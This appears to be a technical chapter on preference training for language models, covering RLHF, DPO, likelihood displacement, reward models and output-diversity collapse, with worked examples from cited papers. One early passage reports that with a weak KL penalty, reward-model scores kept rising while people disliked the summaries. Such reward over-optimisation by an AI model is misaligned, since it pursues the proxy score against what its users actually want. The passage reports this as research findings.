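$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model that training starts from, usually the SFT model. The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second, a reverse KL, penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their final runs, so an answer 100 times as probable as under the SFT model lost 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23, from its score.

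They gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the model's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on. To test how much the second reason matters, they trained models against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. As the penalty fell, labellers at first liked the summaries more. Then the summaries got worse while the reward model's scores kept rising, and eventually high scores went with summaries that people disliked.

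### DPO

RLHF needs a reward model, a language model and a great deal of sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. They start from a known result, that the best model under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving this for the reward gives

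$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training. Substituting into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

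$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \, [\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr)$$

The language model now also acts as a reward model, since $\beta \Delta(y)$ scores an answer. Each training step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder when these scores rank the loser above the winner. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

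### What a comparison does to the other answers

The earlier example had three correct answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer, W, with 0.1. Suppose a judge prefers C to W. The difference between their log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the DPO loss depends only on the logits of C and W. At the start of training, its gradient is $-\beta/2$ on C, $+\beta/2$ on W and zero on A and B. The table compares one DPO step of size 1, with $\beta = 1$, to an SFT step with C as the reference answer.

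| Answer | Before | After SFT on C | After DPO on C over W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| C (correct) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| W (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

SFT raises the probability of C by lowering those of A and B, and leaves W unchanged. DPO raises it mostly by lowering the probability of W. A and B still lose a little because the probabilities must sum to 1, but their ratio stays at 5 to 3. The third premise of the argument against likelihood, that the loss treats every answer except the reference as wrong, therefore doesn't apply to the comparison, even though no one has to list the correct answers.

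The effect of a comparison depends on which pairs the judges see. If a judge has to choose between two correct answers, A and B, training on that choice raises the chosen answer's odds against the other. Let $s$ be the share of judges who prefer A, and let $d$ be the amount by which training has raised the log of A's odds against B. With $\beta = 1$, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = s$. If the judges split evenly, $d$ is zero and the odds don't change. If 60% prefer A, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 1.5, for example from 5:3 to 5:2, and they rise further when $\beta$ is smaller.

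With a single judge, $s$ is either 0 or 1 and the push never stops. This is the sample optimum again, with one verdict per pair in place of one reference per prompt. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, but their labellers agreed with each other only 72% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed many of those labels. As with SFT, similar pairs with opposite verdicts should partly cancel out.

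### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In the four-answer example, each answer had its own logit, and the winner always gained probability. In a real model the winner can lose probability, because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Suppose training cuts the winner's probability to a tenth of what it was and the loser's to a thousandth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the model is now less likely to give the answer the judge preferred.

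Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign when the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. To test whether displacement requires long answers or large data sets, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using answers one token long. They averaged each result over ten prompts.

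| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer, before and at its lowest | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to harmless variants of the preferred answer, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", but when their meanings were similar, much of it could go to an answer that meant the opposite.

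A model represents the text so far as a vector and each token as another vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of the two. In a simplified version of the explanation, each vector is a single number, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the representation of the text in the positive direction, because "No" is the less negative of the two. A move of 0.5 lowers the logit of "Never" by 0.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. If the probabilities began at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", they end at about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.03.

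For longer answers, Razin and colleagues find that displacement is worst when the model represents the winner and loser in similar ways. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the preferred answers, the share of requests it refused in a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented the damage. Another common remedy, adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the winner, worked less well. Several variants of DPO nevertheless include this term, which restores the direct push towards a fixed text that the comparison had replaced.

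### The summarisation experiment of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues made the case for training on preferences with an experiment in summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They began with supervised models trained on about 117,000 posts and the summaries that the posters had written themselves. Labellers from a freelancing site and two labelling companies then compared pairs of summaries, some written by people and some by various models. The researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons. Labellers marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better, but the loss used only which summary they preferred.

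Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 61% figure is not adjusted for the greater length of the preference-trained model's summaries. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicted the labellers' choices from which model wrote the summary and the ratio of the lengths. With the lengths set equal, the larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time.

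The models also did well on news articles, which they had not seen in fine-tuning. Labellers gave the larger model's news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality. A supervised model of the same size, also trained only on Reddit, got 4.41, and one trained on news summaries got 5.4. The last model's summaries were about 300 characters long, compared with 175 for the preference-trained model's, and longer summaries generally scored higher. These news results are better evidence than the Reddit scores that the model had learned something about summaries in general from the labellers' choices.

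Replacing the reference with a comparison does not by itself keep surface form out of the training signal. The reward model was good at catching some errors of substance. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time. It was less reliable on form. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, and the reward model only about 63%. Most of the posts asked for relationship advice, and the smaller reward model seems to have overfitted to them. Given posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, it usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end.

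### The same judgements used in two ways

The 2020 comparison left open whether the supervised models' loss or their data was at fault. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, come closer to an answer by using the same set of comparisons in different ways. They started from a supervised summariser with 770 million parameters. One version continued SFT on the winning summaries and ignored the losing ones. Another used a contrastive loss,

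$$\max\bigl(0, \; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr)$$

which stops pushing once the winner is sufficiently more probable than the loser, together with some cross-entropy on the original references. They also trained a ranking model on the comparisons, had it rank eight of the summariser's own samples for each post, and tried SFT and the contrastive loss on the results. The ranking model then judged each version's output against the human references.

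| Further training | Win rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| SFT on the winners | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| SFT on the best of its own samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| Contrast between winners and losers | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| Contrast between its own ranked samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The preferred summaries were a weak target for SFT because some were poor summaries that had beaten worse ones. SFT on better data, the model's best samples, improved the results but still trailed the contrastive version by about 20 points, so learning what to avoid evidently helped a great deal.

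These figures overstate the advantage of the contrastive loss, since the model trained with it wrote much longer summaries and the judge was trained on the same comparisons. But crowd workers' choices followed the same order. Given four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the one from a contrastive model 73% of the time, the human reference 13%, and each of the two supervised versions 5%. The contrastive model's advantage also held among summaries of similar length.

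### Why the reward model should not help

DPO and the contrastive loss can already use any useful information in losing answers. Yet developers of the most capable models have often preferred to train a reward model first. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is odd. A reward model learns only from the comparisons, by maximum likelihood, so its scores for the language model's new answers contain no new human judgements. Processing data can lose information about its source but never add any, so using a reward model should at best do as well as training directly on the comparisons.

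They prove a version of this. Suppose the reward models can express exactly the same scores as the language models can through their log probabilities, training finds the exact optimum at each stage, and the ideal DPO model is among the available language models. Then RLHF and DPO produce the same model, however many comparisons there are and whichever answers they cover.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the reference policy gives them equal probability, $\beta$ is 1, and 75% of judges prefer A. The best reward model scores A higher than B by log 3, or 1.10. Reinforcement learning against that reward makes A three times as probable as B, for a split of 75 to 25. DPO fits the probabilities directly and reaches the same split, because its loss is lowest when the log-odds of A over B are log 3 higher than under the reference policy.

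A companion theorem covers a method that treats each SFT reference as the winner and a sample from the current model as the loser. For the simplest form of this loss, the average training step is the same as in SFT. Lowering the probability of sampled texts has no effect on average, because the model samples each text in proportion to its probability and the changes cancel out. At least in this form, a losing answer contributes to training only if a judge had a reason to reject it.

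The equivalence of RLHF and DPO assumes that some available language model matches the ideal one. When none does, RLHF with an accurate reward model still finds the best available model, but DPO may produce a worse one, according to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025). Running DPO on fresh samples does not fix this.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues then tested how far practice departs from the theorem, using the Reddit summaries and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Every language model began with the same SFT, and all preference training used the DPO loss with the same settings, so differences in the optimiser could not explain the results.

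The direct version ran DPO on the human comparisons. The indirect version first used those comparisons to train a reward model, built by adding one layer to the same SFT model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. GPT-4o judged the finished models on 600 posts.

The detour through a reward model kept a win rate roughly 10 to 12 points above that of direct DPO across different numbers of comparisons. It also improved a model that had already been through direct DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons. A second pass of direct DPO did not explain the difference.

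### Explanations that fall short

The theorem had ruled this out, so the researchers considered the existing explanations. One is that training on a model's own text is valuable in itself. They object that this explanation lacks a mechanism, since the reward model supplies all the labels for that text. In principle, one could compute the best model for a given reward without sampling.

Another explanation for the gap is that DPO does a poor job of keeping the model close to its reference policy, because a fixed set of pairs provides little information about the other answers the model might write. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but earlier work had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without closing the gap, and their own two versions used the same form of penalty.

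When the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts in the detour, the win rate hardly changed. This seems to count against the idea that the extra samples make a good model easier to find, as a few more filled squares make a Sudoku easier to solve even if they are logically redundant. If that were the explanation, more samples should have helped more.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data, such as the mixture of human and model summaries in the Reddit comparisons. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow data set in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Starting from the SFT model, training through a reward model did only about as well as direct DPO, since both methods used the SFT model's summaries and differed only in who labelled them. But a round of training through a reward model still improved a model that had already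 been through direct DPO, and variety in the data cannot explain that gain.

The last explanation they reject as incomplete is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Reward models do generalise better, but they are also more accurate on new comparisons of the familiar kind. An ordinary reward model, which scores the whole answer at once, beat one that added up log probabilities token by token, and DPO's implied reward did worse still. The models ranked the same way when each picked the best of many samples. Something made the ordinary reward model easier to learn from the same data, and its better generalisation may just be a consequence.

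### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the idea that a good judge is simpler than a good writer. They compare this to a maze, where checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one from any starting point requires knowing the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, a decent judge can be learned from far fewer comparisons than a decent writer. Reinforcement learning can then search among the writers that the judge scores highly, rather than among all possible writers.

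On this account, DPO misses the benefit because it computes its implied reward from token probabilities. The right probability for the first word of an answer depends on how good the possible continuations are. So DPO has to learn the policy directly, even though its loss looks like that of a reward model.

Some of the evidence is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries does not take a large model.

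If the idea is right, the detour should also stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this in two cases. In the first, summaries were at most two words long, which left little to plan, and the detour improved results by about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's. A model can judge by this standard only if it can work out the human summary, in which case it can also write it. The detour didn't help here, even though improvement was possible, since a second pass of direct DPO helped slightly.

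Both results fit the hypothesis, but each also has a more mundane possible explanation. A reward model without access to the human summary of a new post can only predict its wording, so it may have been too inaccurate to train on. The 25 two-word summaries of the same post, sampled at a low temperature, may hardly differ.

### What would count against it

The hypothesis would be in doubt if the detour kept its advantage on tasks where writing is as easy as judging, or lost it on tasks where judging is much easier. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would eventually determine the writer as well. In the summarisation experiment, the gap did not shrink as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that even the full data set is far too small. That may be true, but then this result could not have counted against their hypothesis.

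Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge this more directly in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They agree that DPO's implied reward is usually the less accurate judge, but deny that this is because the model must also write answers. They prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 148. If the reference policy wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model might still write one only once in nearly seven million.

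One experiment tested this on a task where writing an answer should be much harder than judging one: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A one-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly by its implied reward, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But the first model wrote no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

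Their own explanation is that the implied reward depends heavily on particular words. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four fixed phrasings of each, and then tested them on paraphrases. The ordinary reward model ranked every pair correctly, while the implied reward ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the probabilities of certain tokens in a way that lowered those of others with the same meaning, as with "No" and "Never". In more realistic tests with six language models, the implied reward usually did worse than the ordinary reward model on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

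This weakens one step in Swamy and colleagues' account, because we can no longer assume that having to learn to write makes a model a worse judge, but it does not refute the rest. The route-finding experiment measured ranking accuracy, not whether a round of training against a reward model would have produced a better writer. In any case, a model that never writes a valid route would have had no good samples to learn from.

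Results can depend heavily on the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with language models as judges. Training a judge of the same size on the small model's answers brought no improvement over only prompting that judge. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the writer, and its main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters. For the summaries, the size of the reward model hardly mattered. A likely reason for the difference is that checking a piece of mathematics often means redoing much of it.

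In fiction, by contrast, a model may be better at judging than at writing, even without outside help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses comparisons between pairs of answers as the training signal for writing. The trained models beat their base models 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. The paper predicted such a rise because it held that the gap between judging and writing grows with model size. Larger models may also learn more from any training signal, so the trend supports the paper's explanation but doesn't rule out this other one.

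Running DPO on several paraphrases of each preferred and rejected response could help decide between the two explanations of its weakness. If the problem is that DPO relies on particular words, the paraphrases should close much of the gap between DPO and methods that train a reward model first. They should help much less if the problem is that writing is harder to learn than judging, because the model would still have to learn to write.

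## Whether preference methods restore variety

Preference methods usually start from an SFT model that has already lost variety. Training on a comparison leaves most other answers alone, so there is no obvious reason for it to narrow the model's output, but it also doesn't bring back the answers already lost.

### The model that RLHF aims for

We can work out which model would score best under the RLHF objective, and so how much variety to expect even if training goes perfectly. For a single prompt, the objective is

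$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression under the fraction bar is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ makes it one:

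$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training cannot change $Z$, and the KL is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof. DPO starts from the same formula, so it has the same target model.

In an earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the KL penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly.

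With the penalty, the optimum can be quite varied. In the earlier four-answer example, the model gives the correct answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the wrong answer W 0.1. If correct answers have a reward of 1, W has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 0.55, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.01. As $\beta$ approaches zero, W's probability also approaches zero, and the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with the wrong answers removed.

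### Small differences in reward

Rewards from a reward model are rarely tied like this. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that maximizing the objective often reduces variety. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, at $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer ends up $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other.

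If the rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, a difference of 0.1 means that judges choose the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. Few people would want a model to drop an answer that 47.5% of judges prefer. The optimum matches the judges' proportions only when $\beta$ is 1 and the answers start out equally likely. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, an answer that starts out equally likely and that 75% of judges prefer becomes $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) times as likely as its rival.

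Training usually stops well short of the optimum, so real models don't reach such ratios, but more training moves them closer.

### Why lost variety stays lost

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference policy. This holds for every value of $\beta$, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to common answers with the same reward.

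Suppose three SFT steps on B, as in the earlier calculation, have reduced the combined probability of A and C from 0.60 to 0.17. Perfect reward training on right and wrong answers then removes the wrong answer, W, and raises the combined probability of A and C to about 0.18. Before SFT, they made up two thirds of the correct answers.

Preference training can restore an answer if judges prefer it to its rivals. C becomes as likely as A when its reward exceeds A's by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of A's initial probability to C's. If A starts out five times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, a lead of 0.08 is enough, which corresponds to 52% of judges preferring C. But the two answers are equally likely only at that exact lead. If 62% of judges prefer C, its lead is 0.5 and the optimum makes it about 4,400 times as likely as A. So at a low $\beta$, preference training can replace the SFT model's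 most likely answer with another, but it seldom keeps both likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the crossover in a small simulation with two good options, one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicted that the preference would switch at a $\beta$ of about 0.13. In the simulation, it switched at a value between 0.10 and 0.15.

### Forward or reverse KL

A common explanation for collapse is that the RLHF penalty is a reverse KL, which can favour a narrow model over a broad one. On this view, a forward KL should preserve variety.

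GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL stretches over both. A flexible model can match both peaks exactly, and then either KL is zero. In reward training, moreover, switching the penalty to forward KL changes the target itself, which becomes

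$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their old ratio, so forward KL doesn't restore C either.

The choice between forward and reverse KL does make a numerical difference. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, the forward-KL optimum favours the better answer by about 200 to 1, and the reverse-KL optimum by $10^{43}$ to 1. In a few thousand samples, a user would see the second answer occasionally with forward KL and never with reverse KL, though both models have collapsed by most standards. The 2025 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* held that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the starting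 probabilities. The abstract of the 2026 conference version is a little more cautious and includes the type of penalty among the factors that shape the target.

### Collapse beyond the optimum

Real training can narrow a model more than the formula implies. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. The optimum keeps the two numbers in their starting proportions. But across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

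One explanation is that training amplifies whatever the model already does most. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed gradient ascent on the average reward alone, without a KL penalty. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

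In the four-answer example, the average reward is 0.9, so $a$ is 0.1 for each correct answer. The push is 0.05 for A and 0.01 for C. A therefore gains on C even though both are correct, and its push gets stronger as A grows.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but this is true only in the long run. With right-or-wrong rewards, $a$ shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, so A gains on C more and more slowly. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards its starting value, though very weakly at a $\beta$ of 0.001.

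Dymetman offers a different explanation, which partly supports the usual worry about reverse KL. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it may be unable to match the filtered model by spreading its probability over exactly the valid answers. But it can always memorise one valid answer. At a low $\beta$, the objective rewards validity so heavily that a nearly perfect model with a single answer scores higher than a varied one that sometimes makes mistakes.

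The paper demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is valid if its first and last digits match. The model chose each digit using only the one before, so it had no access to the first digit when choosing the third. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous digit. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences with a different middle digit, which this model rarely produced at either setting.

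A large language model can remember the first of three digits, so we can't tell from this example how often the problem arises in practice. Dymetman also reports that a model able to represent the filtered distribution still collapsed at a low $\beta$, because early training steps drove it towards a few valid answers.

### Making good answers equally likely

If the target is the problem, developers can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards of all answers above some quality threshold. Among the good answers in a batch, the method takes the one the reference policy finds most probable as an anchor, $z$, and gives every good answer $y$ the reward

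$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every good answer is equally probable. In the four-answer example with $\beta$ at 0.05, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B gets 1.03 and C gets 1.08, and these small bonuses move the optimum from 5:3:1 to equal shares.

With MARA, many runs of the random-integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' chat requests against a reward model, then used a different reward model to score its answers to creative prompts. The table compares MARA with two standard methods, GRPO and RLOO.

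| | Reward on test prompts | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but its semantic diversity was no higher than the standard methods' and was below the starting model's. The gain in distinct kinds of answer was larger with forward KL, but the standard errors were about 0.25, so this result is suggestive at best. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than the usual method at the lower of two reward thresholds, but their structures were not clearly more varied.

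MARA's formula may help explain why meaning didn't become more varied, because it equalises the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. If one joke has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, giving every wording equal probability makes the first joke 100 times as likely as the second. MARA also raises improbable texts to the level of probable ones whenever they pass the threshold, so a reward model that overrates a strange answer can do more damage than usual.

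### Raters who like familiar text

So far the rewards have been either tied or a fair record of what judges prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges have a bias that makes narrowing worse. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this over to text, they will favour typical answers over unusual ones of the same quality. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

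$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

leaving out a noise term, where $\alpha$ measures the strength of this typicality bias. Substituting it into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Equally good answers now don't even keep their old ratio, because the bias raises it to a power greater than 1.

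To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also got the higher helpfulness score. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

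If $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. A 5:3 ratio between two equally good answers becomes about 31:1, as it would when sampling from the reference policy at a temperature of 0.15. This is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two 100-token answers, a bias of 0.57 per unit of the average is only 0.0057 per unit of the total, and the 5:3 ratio would barely change.

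Quality also depends on more than correctness, and raters may have preferred the more typical answer in a pair because it was clearer or better organised. Stiennon and colleagues found no preference for the more probable summary when both came from models trained on human feedback. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour probable text to some extent, but not that this bias explains most of the collapse.

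### SFT and RLHF compared

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). As *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) summarises their results, SFT tended to give more varied outputs than RLHF, but it overfitted and did worse on inputs unlike its training data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. The loss across prompts means that the model had a recognisable manner whatever the question.

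RLHF normally starts from an SFT model, which may already have lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured semantic diversity at each stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 by having it continue poems. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT removed more than half of the original diversity, and DPO removed about half of what was left.

A later training stage occasionally restores a little variety, as reinforcement learning did for Olmo 3's Think models. That stage had no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum, which assumes one, doesn't apply to it.

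Whether preference training reduces useful variety depends on which answers we count. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) adjusted diversity for quality in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that, on this measure, preference-tuned models kept more diversity among high-quality outputs.

The ranking can reverse when only readable stories are counted. Suppose a base model writes sixteen stories, each with a different plot, but only four are readable. A preference-tuned model writes sixteen readable stories with six plots between them. The base model is more varied overall, but the tuned model offers six readable plots instead of four because it writes more readable stories. The average distance between two readable stories would still be greater for the base model. The number of readable plots matters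 more to someone choosing the best of a batch, while the average distance is a better guide to how alike the stories will be if thousands of people each ask for one.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training. Instead of asking the model for one joke about coffee, verbalized sampling asks for, say, five, with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for one coffee joke, it therefore repeats the same one, but when asked for five, it gives a typical list, which contains five different jokes.

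They tested this on models from several companies, taking 30 answers per prompt in each condition. The scores are semantic diversity in per cent, averaged over the models:

| Prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list, which accounted for nearly nine tenths of the gain for jokes. For stories, adding probabilities made more difference to human raters, who rated the plain list about as varied as single answers (2.76 against 2.74 on a four-point scale) and the list with probabilities more varied (3.06). The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. Poem quality stayed about the same on average, though smaller models wrote somewhat worse with the longer instructions.

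The stated probabilities can be fairly realistic. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states this way, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). When asked for a single state, the model mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

With verbalized sampling, Tülu 3 after DPO kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity on poems, compared with 23.8% with ordinary prompts. This seems to contradict the conclusion in the Olmo 3 study's abstract that developers cannot address the collapse "at inference time alone", meaning without further training.

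The two experiments measured different things. The Sheffield researchers drew separate answers to the same request and based their conclusion on what happened when they switched off the model's written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues changed the request to ask for a list, so the model wrote each new answer with its earlier ones in context. A model may give the same answer in sixteen separate conversations and still be able to list sixteen alternatives. The percentages aren't comparable either, because the studies used different models, tasks and embeddings.

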